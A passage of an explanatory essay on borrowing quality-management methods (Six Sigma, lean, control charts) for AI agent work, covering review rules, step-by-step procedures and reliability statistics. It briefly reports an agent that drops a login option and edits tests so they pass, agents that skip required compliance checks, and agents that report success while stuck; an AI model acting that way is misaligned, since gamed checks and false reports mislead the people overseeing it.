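The firm gains only if someone can tell which page is best. If it picked at random, the page would be worth $5,000 on average, which is what the ten attempts cost. The failed attempts must also be harmless, so this approach suits drafts that can be discarded but not payments that could go to the wrong account.

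Samios, in notes on a talk by Reinertsen, also records the warning that Six Sigma makes people averse to risk, and that a firm that removes variation from product development also removes innovation. The same notes compare product development to writing a recipe. A manufacturer can use one recipe repeatedly, but a developer who produces the same recipe twice has added no value.

### Refunds, invoices and forms

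Much of the work that firms give to agents is closer to following a recipe than writing one. An agent that handles refunds applies an existing policy to one customer after another. Two customers with the same claim should get the same answer, so the firm can't make ten varied decisions on a claim and keep the most interesting. The second refund also matters as much to its customer as the first did to another, whereas a second copy of a sign-up page is worth nothing. The same goes for matching invoices and filling in forms.

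Some quality professionals made this distinction before agents existed. An article in Quality Digest calls temporary, unique work a "project" and ongoing, repetitive work an "operation". It says Six Sigma is not as effective in software development as in manufacturing. Supporters of Six Sigma can accept the distinction, and iSixSigma recommends the method for help desks, arguing that their work resembles other services where Six Sigma has a strong record.

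Both manufacturing and software include one-off and routine work. *Six-sigma Quality Management of Additive Manufacturing* (2026) explains that 3D printing often lacks the long runs of one design that manufacturers need to measure normal variation, which limits Six Sigma there too. Plenty of software work is routine, and Horthy still sends small changes straight to an agent. He trusts agents most where the nearby code has a clear pattern to follow.

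Reeves's argument is hard to extend beyond software because it depends on the compiler. Source code is a design because the compiler builds the product from it. When an agent compares insurance offers, there is no build step, and the customer reads the document the agent wrote. Reinertsen's argument is easier to extend because it only requires that a new answer can be worth more than the usual one and that someone can discard the failures.

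Defenders of the design view could reply that an agent shouldn't do truly repetitive work. It could write an ordinary program once, and the program could do the production. Horthy, for example, spent two hours rewriting the instructions for an early agent that kept running commands in the wrong order. By the end, he had spelled out a sequence that a short script could have run.

But much repetitive work is hard to script. Suppliers send invoices in hundreds of layouts, and customers explain their claims in their own words, so the agent has to make the same decision from inputs that rarely look the same. Of the imaginary firm's three tasks, matching invoices is therefore mostly production, while comparing insurance offers is closer to design. Investigating the slow web pages falls in between, because the cause may be new each time but the search for it follows a routine.

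## The case for borrowing some methods and not others

A firm whose agents both match invoices and compare insurance offers may need more than one kind of quality management. Sitkin, Sutcliffe and Schroeder made this argument about human work in *Distinguishing Control from Learning in Total Quality Management* (1994). Many companies were then adopting total quality management, a movement to extend quality control from the factory floor to the whole organisation. The researchers argued that the movement's usual emphasis on control does not suit work with high task uncertainty. They thought its basic principles could still suit such work if managers pursued learning as a separate goal.

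*Total Quality Control vs. Total Quality Learning* (University of Alberta) gives two versions of each quality principle, one aimed at control and the other at learning. To satisfy customers, a manager who wants control monitors the needs the company already knows about, while one who wants learning looks for new needs and tests whether customers have described theirs correctly. *Practices Associated with Total Quality Control & Total Quality Learning* (University of Alberta, 2000) links control to doing things right the first time, rewarding people for fewer errors and using standard statistics. It links learning to trying things that have only a moderate chance of success but will probably teach something, and to changing the measures as the work changes.

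The imaginary firm could therefore chart the error rate of its invoice matching and try to lower it. For insurance comparisons, a low error rate might only mean that every customer was getting the same safe comparison, so the firm would do better to ask customers whether the agent had compared the things they cared about.

### Standard, routine and non-routine work

A lot of work falls between these two. Paul Lillrank, a professor of quality management in Finland, compared the whole range to a broom in *The broom and nonroutine processes* (2002). The hard end of the stick represents standard processes, which repeat closely enough for a firm to standardise them. The middle represents routine processes, which repeat in similar but not identical ways. The loose end represents non-routine processes, which have little repetition or predictability. Lillrank wrote again about quality in each class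 in a 2003 article in *Organization Studies*.

Three things decide where a task belongs: how predictable its inputs are, how much of the rule for acting on them someone can write down, and how clearly the firm knows and checks its target. The imaginary firm's tasks might be placed like this:

| Class | Agent task | Inputs | Rule for acting on them | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Matching payments to invoices in one electronic format | The same fields every time | Fully written down | Every payment matches an invoice or goes on a list of exceptions |
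| Routine | Finding out why a web page loads slowly | Different pages, similar symptoms | A list of usual causes, then judgement | The page loads fast enough |
| Non-routine | Comparing insurance offers for a business with unusual risks | New each time | Mostly judgement | Unclear until the customer explains what matters |

Small changes can move a task. Matching invoices that arrive in hundreds of layouts, for example, would be routine work instead of standard.

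One job can also contain more than one class. Lillrank (2015), in *The Ontology and Epistemology of Service Quality*, separates the design of a patient's care plan from its execution. There is no absolute standard for a good plan, so a hospital can only compare its results with those of other hospitals and with its own past. The finished plan then serves as a specification, and the hospital can count departures from it, such as medication errors and unplanned waits. An insurance comparison divides the same way. Deciding what matters to the customer takes judgement, but the agent either copied the premiums correctly or it didn't, and the firm could put copying errors on a control chart.

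*Improving healthcare through process standardization* (Rusjan and Kiauta, 2019) applied the three classes of work (standard, routine and non-routine) to a general hospital. A task force there had set one basic sequence of treatment for all departments, though the activities within it still differed by class. Rusjan and Kiauta found the classes useful for managing and measuring the work, but they studied only one hospital and had no comparison group.

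### Lean methods at Wipro

Better evidence comes from Wipro Technologies, an Indian company that writes custom software. In 2004 it began trying lean production, the approach Toyota developed for making cars with little waste. Staats, Brunner and Upton (2011), in *Lean Principles, Learning, and Knowledge Work*, saw reasons to doubt that it would work. Toyota doesn't redesign a car halfway down the production line, but software customers often change their requirements during a project. Much of the work in software is also invisible until it is nearly finished, and a flaw in the overall design may emerge only once someone has worked out the details.

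Wipro introduced lean methods one project at a time, so the researchers could compare lean projects with ordinary ones from the same period. They had complete data on 92 lean and 1,111 other development projects that finished between January 2005 and June 2007. They first compared the two groups as a whole, then paired each lean project with an ordinary one that had the same business unit, contract type and end year, and was as close as possible in planned hours and duration. They also made a second set of pairs that took account of the amount of code.

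Lean projects used fewer hours relative to their estimates in all three comparisons. They also did better against their schedules, though in the pairs matched on code the difference could easily have been due to chance. Their overruns in hours and time varied less. An article by Staats and Upton, reposted as *lean knowledge work* (2015), reports that lean projects took 5% less time than expected on average, while the others finished roughly on time. Lean projects came in 9% under budget and the others 2%.

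Customers found slightly fewer defects per thousand lines of code in the lean projects, but the difference was not statistically significant. Staats and colleagues call this puzzling because lean production usually improves quality in factories. Wipro's standards may already have been high, and only 50 lean projects had data from customers' tests, so the comparison could have missed a modest improvement.

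Some lean methods carried over to software better than others. Specifying each task in detail, the most factory-like method, seemed to bring smaller gains than the rest. It did help a team building electronic forms for an insurer in many countries, because the team could use one standard way of making a form throughout. Other methods made problems visible sooner. Teams built software in short cycles so that customers could try it early, and posted a daily chart of each person's tasks and progress so that managers could see who was stuck. Another team, upgrading a website with 680 components, converted each one when a page needed it instead of converting them all in one batch, and found that 200 didn't need converting.

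Normand complains in *3 models of software development as a factory* that programmers who take only what suits them from manufacturing often know little about it. They imagine workers turning the same screw on a thousand cars, and so miss some of the best parts of modern factory work. Wipro's experience supports the complaint, since a manager who pictured factories that way would have started by specifying tasks in detail.

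The study has several weaknesses. Wipro did not assign projects to the two groups at random, so better managers might have chosen lean methods, though the lean managers' annual ratings were about the same as those of other managers, which makes this less likely. To count as lean, a project needed a short training session (typically four hours), a good-faith effort and documented use of one technique, so some teams may have changed very little. Staats and colleagues could not rule out that Wipro had closed some lean projects because they were going badly. Their statistics compare whole projects, while the ranking of individual methods rests on interviews and case studies.

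The results also come from people, and some of the methods may have worked for reasons that apply only to people. A quality manager told the researchers that asking for help wasn't part of Wipro's culture. The daily chart made this less of a problem. An agent that gets stuck isn't reluctant to ask for help, though it may still report success.

### Osmani's rule for unattended agents

People carried out and checked the work on Wipro's lean projects. A firm that uses agents must also decide which of their results a person needs to see. Addy Osmani's *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (July 2026) proposes a rule for loops, in which one agent repeats a single job, checking the result each time, until it meets some condition. Under this rule, a loop may run without human review if its check is cheap, frequent and hard to fake, and if a wrong result would not be expensive.

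Osmani takes his example of a suitable loop from Horthy. Every night, an agent looks for one bad pattern in the code, such as a setting marked optional for no reason. It fixes what it finds and opens one small pull request, which the team can read in the morning. An automatic check can confirm that the pattern is gone, and a mistake would do little damage.

Osmani's opposite example is a billing system. Its checks may be just as easy to run and just as frequent, since a program can quickly confirm that an invoice adds up. But an invoice can add up and still charge the customer for a service they cancelled. Osmani wants a person to review such work, along with changes to login systems and to the public interfaces that other companies' software relies on.

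The rule is less clear about expensive errors that a machine can reliably catch. At one point Osmani requires review where a wrong answer is expensive and only a person can catch it. That would let some billing changes skip review, but his advice on billing is more cautious. The cautious reading is safer for a new loop, because a firm can't yet know which errors its checks will miss.

How hard a check is to fake also depends on what it covers. In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (Osmani, 2026), an agent has to add GitHub as a login option. The page has room for only three options, so the agent drops one that customers wanted and changes the tests to match, and all the tests pass. A check that the agent can edit fails Osmani's rule, even if it takes little effort and runs often.

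The length of an agent's loop also matters. Osmani repeats Horthy's rule of thumb that an agent is dependable for three to ten steps and starts to lose track of its task after twenty. A short loop is also easier to check because there are fewer steps where a mistake could go unnoticed.

Osmani warns against applying the same level of review to all agent work. With no review, a team may have to tear down everything after four months, as in Horthy's trial, while reviewing everything makes people the bottleneck. Osmani gives agents more freedom as they succeed at similar tasks in the same project. A factory relaxes inspection of a stable process for a similar reason, and both practices depend on the next task resembling the earlier ones.

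### Feeding an agent one step at a time

Detailed task specification seemed to help least at Wipro, but agents might benefit from it more than people do. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) tested this with standard operating procedures, the written instructions companies use for repeated work. Its 13 sets of tasks included classifying dangerous goods, handling customer complaints and collecting patients' details. The agents used simulated tools that returned prepared results.

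Each agent did the tasks under two conditions, with the same procedure in both. In the first, it received the whole procedure at the start and chose its own path through it. In the second, a server released each new step only after the agent had carried out the previous one and reported back. The experiment comprised 15,475 trials with four models that anyone can download.

Ordinary accuracy is the share of trials with a correct answer. A stricter measure, grounded accuracy, counts a correct answer only if the agent also followed the procedure, meaning that it used at least half of the expected tools. The table leaves out one set of tasks for which this test was unreliable.

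| Model | Trials that followed the procedure | Change in ordinary accuracy (points) | Change in grounded accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B (small) | 76% → 95% | +2.3 | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (large) | 86% → 97% | −2.5 | +0.4 |
| GLM 5 (large) | 92% → 99% | −4.7 | −2.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 (most capable) | 95% → 99% | −3.8 | −1.7 |

All four models followed the procedure more closely. The small model gained 6.5 points of grounded accuracy, while the stronger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of ordinary accuracy. Comparing these two measures directly overstates the contrast, because the small model's ordinary accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, which could be chance. About two-thirds of its gain in grounded accuracy came from answers that would have been correct anyway but were now reached by following the procedure.

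One set of tasks resembled the checks a bank makes on business customers. When the agents had the whole procedure in advance, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came from trials that skipped the prescribed checks. When they received one step at a time, the share fell to 0% to 8%. An inspector who looked only at the answers would have passed all these correct answers, but a bank that must prove it made the checks would consider those reached without them defective.

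The losses were largest where the right next step in a procedure depended on an earlier result. Grounded accuracy in classifying videos fell by an average of 21.6 points across the four models, but it rose by 39.8 points in detecting faked web traffic, where agents had often ignored the procedure. Working one step at a time also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much.

Requiring an agent to use only half the expected tools is a lenient test of whether it followed a procedure. If the test required all of them, GLM 5 and Kimi would have followed the procedure slightly less often under the one-step method. Schabert and Peters distrust the stricter test because the benchmark doesn't list which tools each task needs.

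The experiment suggests that weak models need standardised work to help them keep to a long procedure, while strong ones mostly manage without it and may do worse if they can't look ahead. But standardised work also gives a bank evidence that the checks took place, which it needs however capable the model is. Four models are too few to establish a trend, especially as GLM 5 lost more accuracy than the more capable Kimi. The accuracy losses might also shrink if the server chose each step according to the previous result, as Schabert and Peters propose.

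The step-by-step records also helped to find a fault in the procedure, a use that a factory manager would recognise. In an early trial on customer complaints, agents that received one step at a time scored 14 points lower than those given the whole procedure. The records showed that the written procedure led agents to escalate a complaint before checking whether it was already resolved. Another agent reordered the steps within a minute, and the gap fell to four points. Because the work was standardised, the same mistake kept recurring, which did harm but also made the mistake easier to find and fix.

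### Sorting tasks in advance

Advice that depends on the kind of task is useless if a firm can't tell what kind it has until the agent has finished. Researchers who study business processes have faced the same problem. Zelt, Schmiedel and vom Brocke (2018), in *Understanding the nature of processes*, object that common categories, such as "core" and "support" processes, are too broad to show a manager how to run a particular process. From 72 articles they collected 36 ways processes differ and reduced them to five: how much the people involved depend on one another, how much those people's experience and goals differ, how far they can follow an objective procedure, how often something unexpected happens, and how important the process is to the organisation.

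A manager can ask these questions before work starts, but still has to decide how many surprises would make a control chart unsuitable. Lillrank's classes, which Lillrank acknowledges often overlap, have the same difficulty. A firm could test its sorting by having two people classify the same 100 tasks separately. If they often disagreed, the classes would be a poor guide to which tasks need review.

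Osmani's rule comes closer to meeting the objection. It is based on how the work can be checked and how serious a mistake would be, which a firm can often assess before an agent begins. But some tasks change along the way. An agent that investigates a slow web page may find an oversized image, which it can safely shrink, or a fault in the payment database, which it should leave to a person.

Some software teams sort their work twice, once before a run and once after it. Osmani describes how Warp, which makes tools for coding agents, labels each incoming request as ready to build, ready to specify, short of information or on hold. Vercel, a web-hosting company, sorts finished runs into successful, flawed, blocked and manual, the last for work its software factory isn't yet allowed to do alone. Only successful runs go into use. The second sort catches some of the first one's mistakes, but by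 then the firm has paid for the run. In Osmani's small software factory, one feature for a film app took seven minutes. Another took 56 because the checks rejected it twice and a person had to make a decision.

The one-step experiment suggests that choosing a method is harder than sorting tasks, because the right method can also depend on the model. The biggest gains came where agents had been following the procedure badly. A firm can discover that only by running the agents, whereas it can see whether a procedure branches by reading it. On the patient intake task, GLM 5's grounded accuracy rose from 48% to 100% when it received one step at a time. Kimi's fell from 98% to 91% on the same procedure, though a drop that small on a single set of tasks could be chance. Without a trial run, a firm would have had no reason to treat the two models differently.

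## Whether random, varied tasks can be treated as one process

A firm that tries an agent on a task once learns only how that run went, because another run of the same task may end differently. The next task may also be easier or harder. An error rate therefore combines random variation between runs with lasting differences between tasks, and these need different remedies.

### Chance and difficulty

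Let p be the agent's chance of success on a given task. Pick a task at random, run it once, and record 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The variance of such results (the square of their standard deviation) splits into two terms:

Var = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

E is the average over all tasks. The chance term, E[p(1 − p)], is largest when every task has a 50% chance of success and zero when each task either always succeeds or always fails. The difficulty term, Var(p), measures how much the chance of success varies between tasks.

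Suppose half of a firm's tasks always succeed and the other half succeed 60% of the time, for an average of 80%. If p is a task's probability of success, the chance term is the average of p(1 − p), which is 0 for the reliable tasks and 0.24 for the others, giving 0.12. The difficulty term is 0.2², or 0.04, because every task's p is 0.2 from the average. Chance therefore accounts for three-quarters of the total variance of 0.16.

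The terms always add up to P(1 − P), where P is the average success rate (here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16). The limits on the imaginary firm's control chart depend only on that average, so they are right even for a random sample of very different tasks, each run once, provided the mix of tasks stays the same from week to week.

A language model can give different results from the same input. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one. The temperature setting controls how often it picks a less probable token, and at zero it should always take the most probable one. Output still varies even at zero, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) traces partly to rounding.

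Rounding can lead an agent to different answers when it repeats the same task. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but still round, and the order of their additions can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks. The agent may then search for a different phrase, open a different page and end up with a different answer.

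Other variation comes from outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) cites slow or failing web services, retry rules, and scoring programs that rely on approximate matches.

### Two agents that succeed 90% of the time

Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, and agent B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

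| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Chance term | 0.09 | 0 |
| Difficulty term | 0 | 0.09 |
| Five successes in five runs | 59% | 90% |
| At least one success in five runs | 99.999% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

Agent A's chance of succeeding on all five runs of a task is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%. Researchers call the first measure pass^5 and the second pass@5. Both are 90% for agent B, because its five runs of a task always end the same way.

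Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the task's success rate, and averaging over the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), this score is the chance term on a different scale.

Rerunning a failed task helps only agent A. If the firm can reliably recognise failures, agent A needs an average of 1.11 runs per task to succeed. Agent B will fail the same 10% of tasks however often it tries. A vote among five runs, the method of the Six Sigma Agent, would cut agent A's error rate from 10% to about 0.9% and leave agent B's unchanged.

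Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless prefer failures like agent B's, because engineers can find the tasks it gets wrong and either fix the cause or keep the agent away from them. In their own test system, a missing software component made the agents fail every task that involved an Excel file. A single repair helped where reruns would not have. This advantage disappears if the firm can't tell which tasks agent B will fail, and a customer who requests one of those tasks is worse off with agent B.

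A firm can find out which agent it has by running 50 tasks twice each, instead of running everything five times. Agent A's two runs will disagree on about nine of the tasks, and agent B's on none. Half the share of tasks with a disagreement is an estimate of the chance term. Repeating tasks is safe for invoice matching on a copy of the accounts, but not for making payments.

### How much of the variance is chance

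Mustahsan and colleagues at the search company You.com measured the split on GAIA, a set of questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps. They ran each question 64 times and used the intraclass correlation, which is the difficulty term's share of the total variance. It is 0 for agent A and 1 for agent B.

| GAIA level | GPT-4o with search | GPT-5 with search |
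|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 0.561 | 0.774 |
| 2 | 0.662 | 0.745 |
| 3 (hardest) | 0.304 | 0.629 |

Chance thus accounted for about a quarter of the variance in GPT-5's results on the easier questions and more than a third on the hardest. It can account for more, as in *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that talk to customers by voice, where the scenario accounted for only 27% to 31% of the variance in whether the agent completed the task. *EVA-Bench* removed differences between its subject areas before calculating these percentages, so they aren't fully comparable with GAIA's.

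Mustahsan and colleagues advise firms to trust a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also rises. This is poor advice for some agents. An agent that succeeded 99% of the time on every task would have an intraclass correlation of zero, but hardly anyone would call it unreliable. Intraclass correlation can also rank models differently from outcome consistency. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o answered only 6.6% correctly, and because it nearly always failed, its outcome consistency works out at about 0.83. GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly and had the higher intraclass correlation, but its outcome consistency was only about 0.63. A firm should therefore look at the success rate and both terms of the variance instead of relying on one score.

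*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a similar split to compare agent set-ups. It also warns that pooling raw scores from several tasks counts differences between the tasks as differences between the set-ups, which makes the comparison look more decisive than it is.

The split also shows how to spend a limited budget for testing. If n tasks each get T runs, the variance of the measured success rate is

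Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nT)

More runs per task reduce only the chance term in the error, while more tasks reduce both the chance and difficulty terms. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to divide 400 runs among tasks when the difficulty term is five times the chance term. Testing 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than testing ten tasks 40 times each. Repeating the same tasks soon adds little precision. With 73% accuracy and an intraclass correlation of 0.66, running 50 questions 64 times each gives a standard error of about 5 points, compared with 0.8 points if all 3,200 results were independent.

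The imaginary firm should therefore spend most of its 50 weekly reviews on different tasks if it wants to know its average error rate. It should also repeat a few tasks, because single runs can't show whether its failures are like agent A's or agent B's.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA's 165 questions and τ-bench's airline tasks, in which the agent acts as a customer service representative and can change bookings or issue refunds. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Such errors can distort the split because a task with a wrong answer key looks like one that a competent agent always fails.

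Every agent did each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed users to set it. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of every task. In separate runs, they made tools fail 20% of the time and changed tool details such as date formats and field names.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public results page, lists outcome consistency scores between 0.55 and 0.87. These scores are somewhat too high, because with only five runs per task, luck makes an agent look more consistent than it is. Agent A would score 0.71 on average instead of its true 0.64. Scores in the study's first version were too low, because a mistake in the formula gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed. Agent A would have scored about 0.59 under that formula. Readers pointed out the mistake, and the published version corrects it.

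According to a rough estimate from the tracker's figures, chance accounts for between about a quarter and a little over half of the variance for each of the 15 agents, after correcting for the small number of runs. The share is lowest for an agent with 79% accuracy and highest for one with 50%. The estimate averages two benchmarks, so it counts the difference between them as a difference in difficulty.

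Consistency doesn't reliably improve with capability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Consistency also depends on the work. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's overall consistency was 0.61 on one benchmark, where it was right 62.8% of the time, and 0.84 on the other, where it was right 79.5% of the time. Overall consistency also counts how similar the agent's actions and running costs were from run to run. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes it harder for a firm to audit how they reached a result.

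Most agents lost little accuracy when tools failed, and several lost none. Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more, by 4% for the least sensitive agent and about 25% for the most sensitive. The loss was generally greater on GAIA than on τ-bench. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start an entirely different search, whereas a reworded request on τ-bench still leads to one of a few valid actions.

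Tasks are harder to classify as the same when an agent's success can depend on their wording. A customer who writes "cancel my subscription" and one who writes "end my plan" want the same thing, but the agent's chance of success may differ. If a firm sorted its requests by purpose, the chance of success would still vary within each group, partly because of phrasing alone.

The study's main conclusion is that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Its overall reliability score averages consistency, resistance to disturbances such as rewording, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. It excludes error severity because an average could hide rare disasters. Agents' scores improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for such a broad claim, and the study used only one set of tools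 and instructions for each.

The newer models tested so far fit the pattern. The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. The tracker still had the same 15 agents in late November 2026, so it has no data on later models.

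A larger 2026 test by Toloka, which sells data and testing for AI, covered 18 models and more than 75,000 graded runs of office tasks. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that GPT-5.5 came first, succeeding in all five runs on 52% of tasks. An agent with an 88% chance of success on every task could get that result, but so could one that always succeeds on 52% of tasks and fails at least sometimes on the others. Failed tasks would need to be rerun in the first case, while the agent might need repairs in the second.

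### When the mix of work changes

Neither chance nor varied tasks are enough to mislead the firm's control chart, but a change in the mix is. Suppose its agents make errors on 1% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. When 90% of the work is easy, the average error rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

If the firm wins a new customer and half of its work is now hard, the average becomes

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%

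The error rate has almost tripled, though the agents are exactly as good at each kind of task as before. With 50 reviews a week, the chart's upper limit is 7.7%, so four defects trigger an investigation. This would happen in about 1.5% of weeks before the change and about 30% after it. Reviewing more work makes the false lead more likely. With 200 reviews a week, the limit falls to 4.8% and the chart triggers an investigation in about two weeks out of three.

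The alarm is right in the sense that the firm's customers are receiving more defective work. It misleads only a manager who takes it as evidence that the agents have got worse and changes their instructions.

A change in the mix can also hide a real decline. Suppose the share of hard tasks falls from half back to 10%, while the agents' error rates triple to 3% on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones. The average is then 5.7%, almost the same as the 5.5% before, so the chart gives no signal. Even with a steady mix, a decline in a small part of the work is hard to detect. If hard tasks are 10% of the work and their error rate doubles to 20%, the average rises only from 1.9% to 2.9%, and the firm would wait about 18 weeks for a signal.

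The firm could keep a separate chart for each kind of task, but that would divide the data. Only five of the 50 weekly reviews would be of hard tasks, and reviewers would find one defect in them every two weeks. The firm could review a higher proportion of the hard tasks, then weight the results by each kind's actual share of the work to get the average defect rate. It would still need to know which tasks were hard before it saw the results.

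### The dispute over control charts in software

Software managers faced the same problem with human programmers. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, rated organisations' maturity on a five-level scale and required statistical process control for any level above 3. It also published a guidebook on using control charts to judge whether a software process was stable (Software Engineering Institute, 1997).

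In a conference talk, *Could the Software Engineering Institute be Wrong About Statistical Process Control?*, Raczynski (2007) accused managers of something no statistician would do, which is to "mix data from different assembly lines in a single control chart". Every piece of software work has different inputs, as if a production line for screws kept changing metals. If a manager charts each kind of work separately, each chart has too few points to be useful. Raczynski made the case again in *IEEE Software* in 2008 with Bill Curtis, who had helped write the maturity scale.

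As with Six Sigma, it is hard to decide what counts as one opportunity for a defect. Raczynski illustrates this with two 31-line programs that have the same score on a standard measure of complexity. One asks for two numbers and compares them. An experienced programmer would need a while to work out what the other does, so it offers far more opportunities for a mistake.

Supporters could cite *Statistical process control* (Florac, Carleton and Barnard, 2000), which applied these methods to the process behind the Space Shuttle's onboard software. The National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) says that the contractor believed in building quality into the software and collected data for statistical tracking. The Shuttle was probably a favourable case, because one contractor developed and maintained a single safety-critical system, so many of its jobs would have been similar.

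The most revealing evidence comes from a supporter at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. Florence, in *CMM Level 4 Quantitative Analysis and Defect Prevention With Project Examples*, concludes that control charts work easily and effectively in software, and gives three examples from a large project in which a chart signalled a problem:

| Work reviewed | Result that set off the alarm | Upper limit | Cause |
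|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 28.9 defects per 100 requirements | 14.5 | The sample described screens for users, while the others described applications |
| Code, 1997 | 65 defects per 1,000 lines | 56.5 | Programmers didn't yet know the project's new coding standards |
| Code, 1998 | 60 defects per 1,000 lines | 42.8 | The sample was database code, while the others were application code |

Only the second alarm came from a change in how people worked, and the project responded by planning training whenever it introduced something new. The other two came from putting different kinds of work on one chart, which was Raczynski's complaint. Florence removed the unusual samples, and the remaining points fell within their limits. That was reasonable here, but a team could bring any chart under control this way if it always found a reason to call an awkward result unusual.

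Published successes with control charts in software were scarce. Raczynski expected to find hundreds of papers showing that the charts had improved software work, but found only a few, which mostly discussed the method without changing the work. Baldassarre and colleagues, who favour adapting the charts, also found few successful cases. However, *Monitoring the software development process using a short-run control chart* (Chang and Tong, 2012) says that Hitachi's software company used them and that another study reported that they paid for themselves.

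Chang and Tong also collected the obstacles that eight earlier studies had identified. Agents make some of these easier to overcome:

| Obstacle with human programmers | With agents |
|---|---|
| People vary for reasons that are hard to trace or remove | Smaller, because engineers can replay runs and repair tools |
| One chart mixes several kinds of work | Unchanged |
| Each kind of work supplies too few results | Smaller for tasks that the firm can safely repeat, unchanged for one-off tasks |
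| A suitable measure is hard to choose | Mostly unchanged |
| Separating the data creates too many charts | Smaller, because software can maintain them |

Raczynski lists reasons why a programmer's work might suddenly change, including a divorce, a hangover and an interfering mother-in-law. None of these apply to agents, whose special causes are more like a factory's. Replacing the missing Excel component solved the problem for good, as replacing the worn roller did on Raczynski's screw line.

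Baldassarre and colleagues describe another difference between manufacturing and software, which also applies to agents. Stopping a production line is expensive, so factories choose limits that rarely give false alarms. Software teams can stop and restart cheaply, and can correct a faulty product instead of throwing it away, so they can accept more false alarms to catch more real changes. Baldassarre and colleagues also recommend looking for trends instead of reacting to single points, since a one-off result in software often has a temporary cause.

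Some statisticians now want to apply these methods to AI systems. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that monitoring a language model in use is a problem of statistical process control. The operator scores each completed interaction, for example on accuracy, and combines the scores into a running statistic. When the statistic crosses a threshold, the operator investigates and may recalibrate the system, call in human reviewers or suspend a feature.

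Xie's article is a proposal and reports no experiment. Xie acknowledges that users' requests change over time, that one interaction can influence the next, and that a shift may come from the requests, the model, its tools or its information sources. To tell whether the agents caused an alarm, the firm has to separate changes in the work from changes in how well the agents do it.

### Charts for small batches

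Factories have a similar problem. A workshop that makes 12 shafts of one size and then eight of another has too few of either for an ordinary control chart, because textbooks recommend 20 to 30 samples of four or five pieces each to set the chart's limits. Chang and Tong describe several charts for such short production runs.

The simplest plots each part's deviation from its own target. A 20 mm shaft that measures 20.04 mm and a 50 mm shaft that measures 50.04 mm both appear at +0.04, so one chart can follow the machine through both jobs. This works if all the parts vary by about the same amount. If they don't, the workshop divides each deviation by the usual standard deviation for that part:

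z = (M − T)/σ

where M is the measurement, T the target and σ the standard deviation. The limits are then ±3 for every part.

Another version, the Q chart, doesn't require the workshop to know the average or standard deviation in advance, so it can start with the third measurement. It compares each new measurement with the earlier ones, allows for how few there are, and converts the result to a scale on which the limits are again ±3.

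Chang and Tong tested the Q chart on invented data about code reviews, in which reviewers read hard code at about 150 lines an hour, medium code at 200 and easy code at 250. They added one review of hard code at 225 lines an hour, fast enough to suggest skimming. This review fell within the limits of 63 and 351 on a chart of all 28 reviews. It also fell within the limits on a chart of only the hard code, because one odd value among ten reviews was enough to widen them. The eight earlier reviews of hard code averaged 149 lines an hour with a standard deviation of about 13, so the new one was about six standard deviations away. The Q chart flagged it with a score of about 3.4, after adjusting for the small amount of data.

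The test was easy because the planted value was 50% above normal. The paper also describes a trial of the chart on a real project that lasted up to a year. The chart signalled when an index of progress against the schedule fell from 1.28 to 0.77. The project manager hardly needed the signal, because any value below 1 already means that a project is behind schedule.

The imaginary firm could use the same idea. Its results are only right or wrong, so instead of a target measurement it would use the number of defects it expects from the week's mix of reviews. In a week with 45 easy reviews and five hard ones, it expects 0.95 defects, with a standard deviation of about 0.95. Four defects would give z = 3.2 and a signal. In a week with 25 of each, it expects 2.75 defects, with a standard deviation of 1.58. Four defects would then give z = 0.8 and no signal, so the firm would not spend time looking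 for a fault in the agents.

Treating varied tasks as one process depends on knowing the expected error rate for each task. A workshop gets its target from the drawing, even for a part it has never made. No specification gives an agent's chance of success, so the firm has to estimate it from earlier tasks of the same kind or from repeated runs. If the task is to compare insurance offers for a business with unusual risks, there may be no similar earlier task. The firm could run the comparison many times, but unless someone has checked what the right answer looks like, those runs measure only the agent's consistency, not its accuracy.

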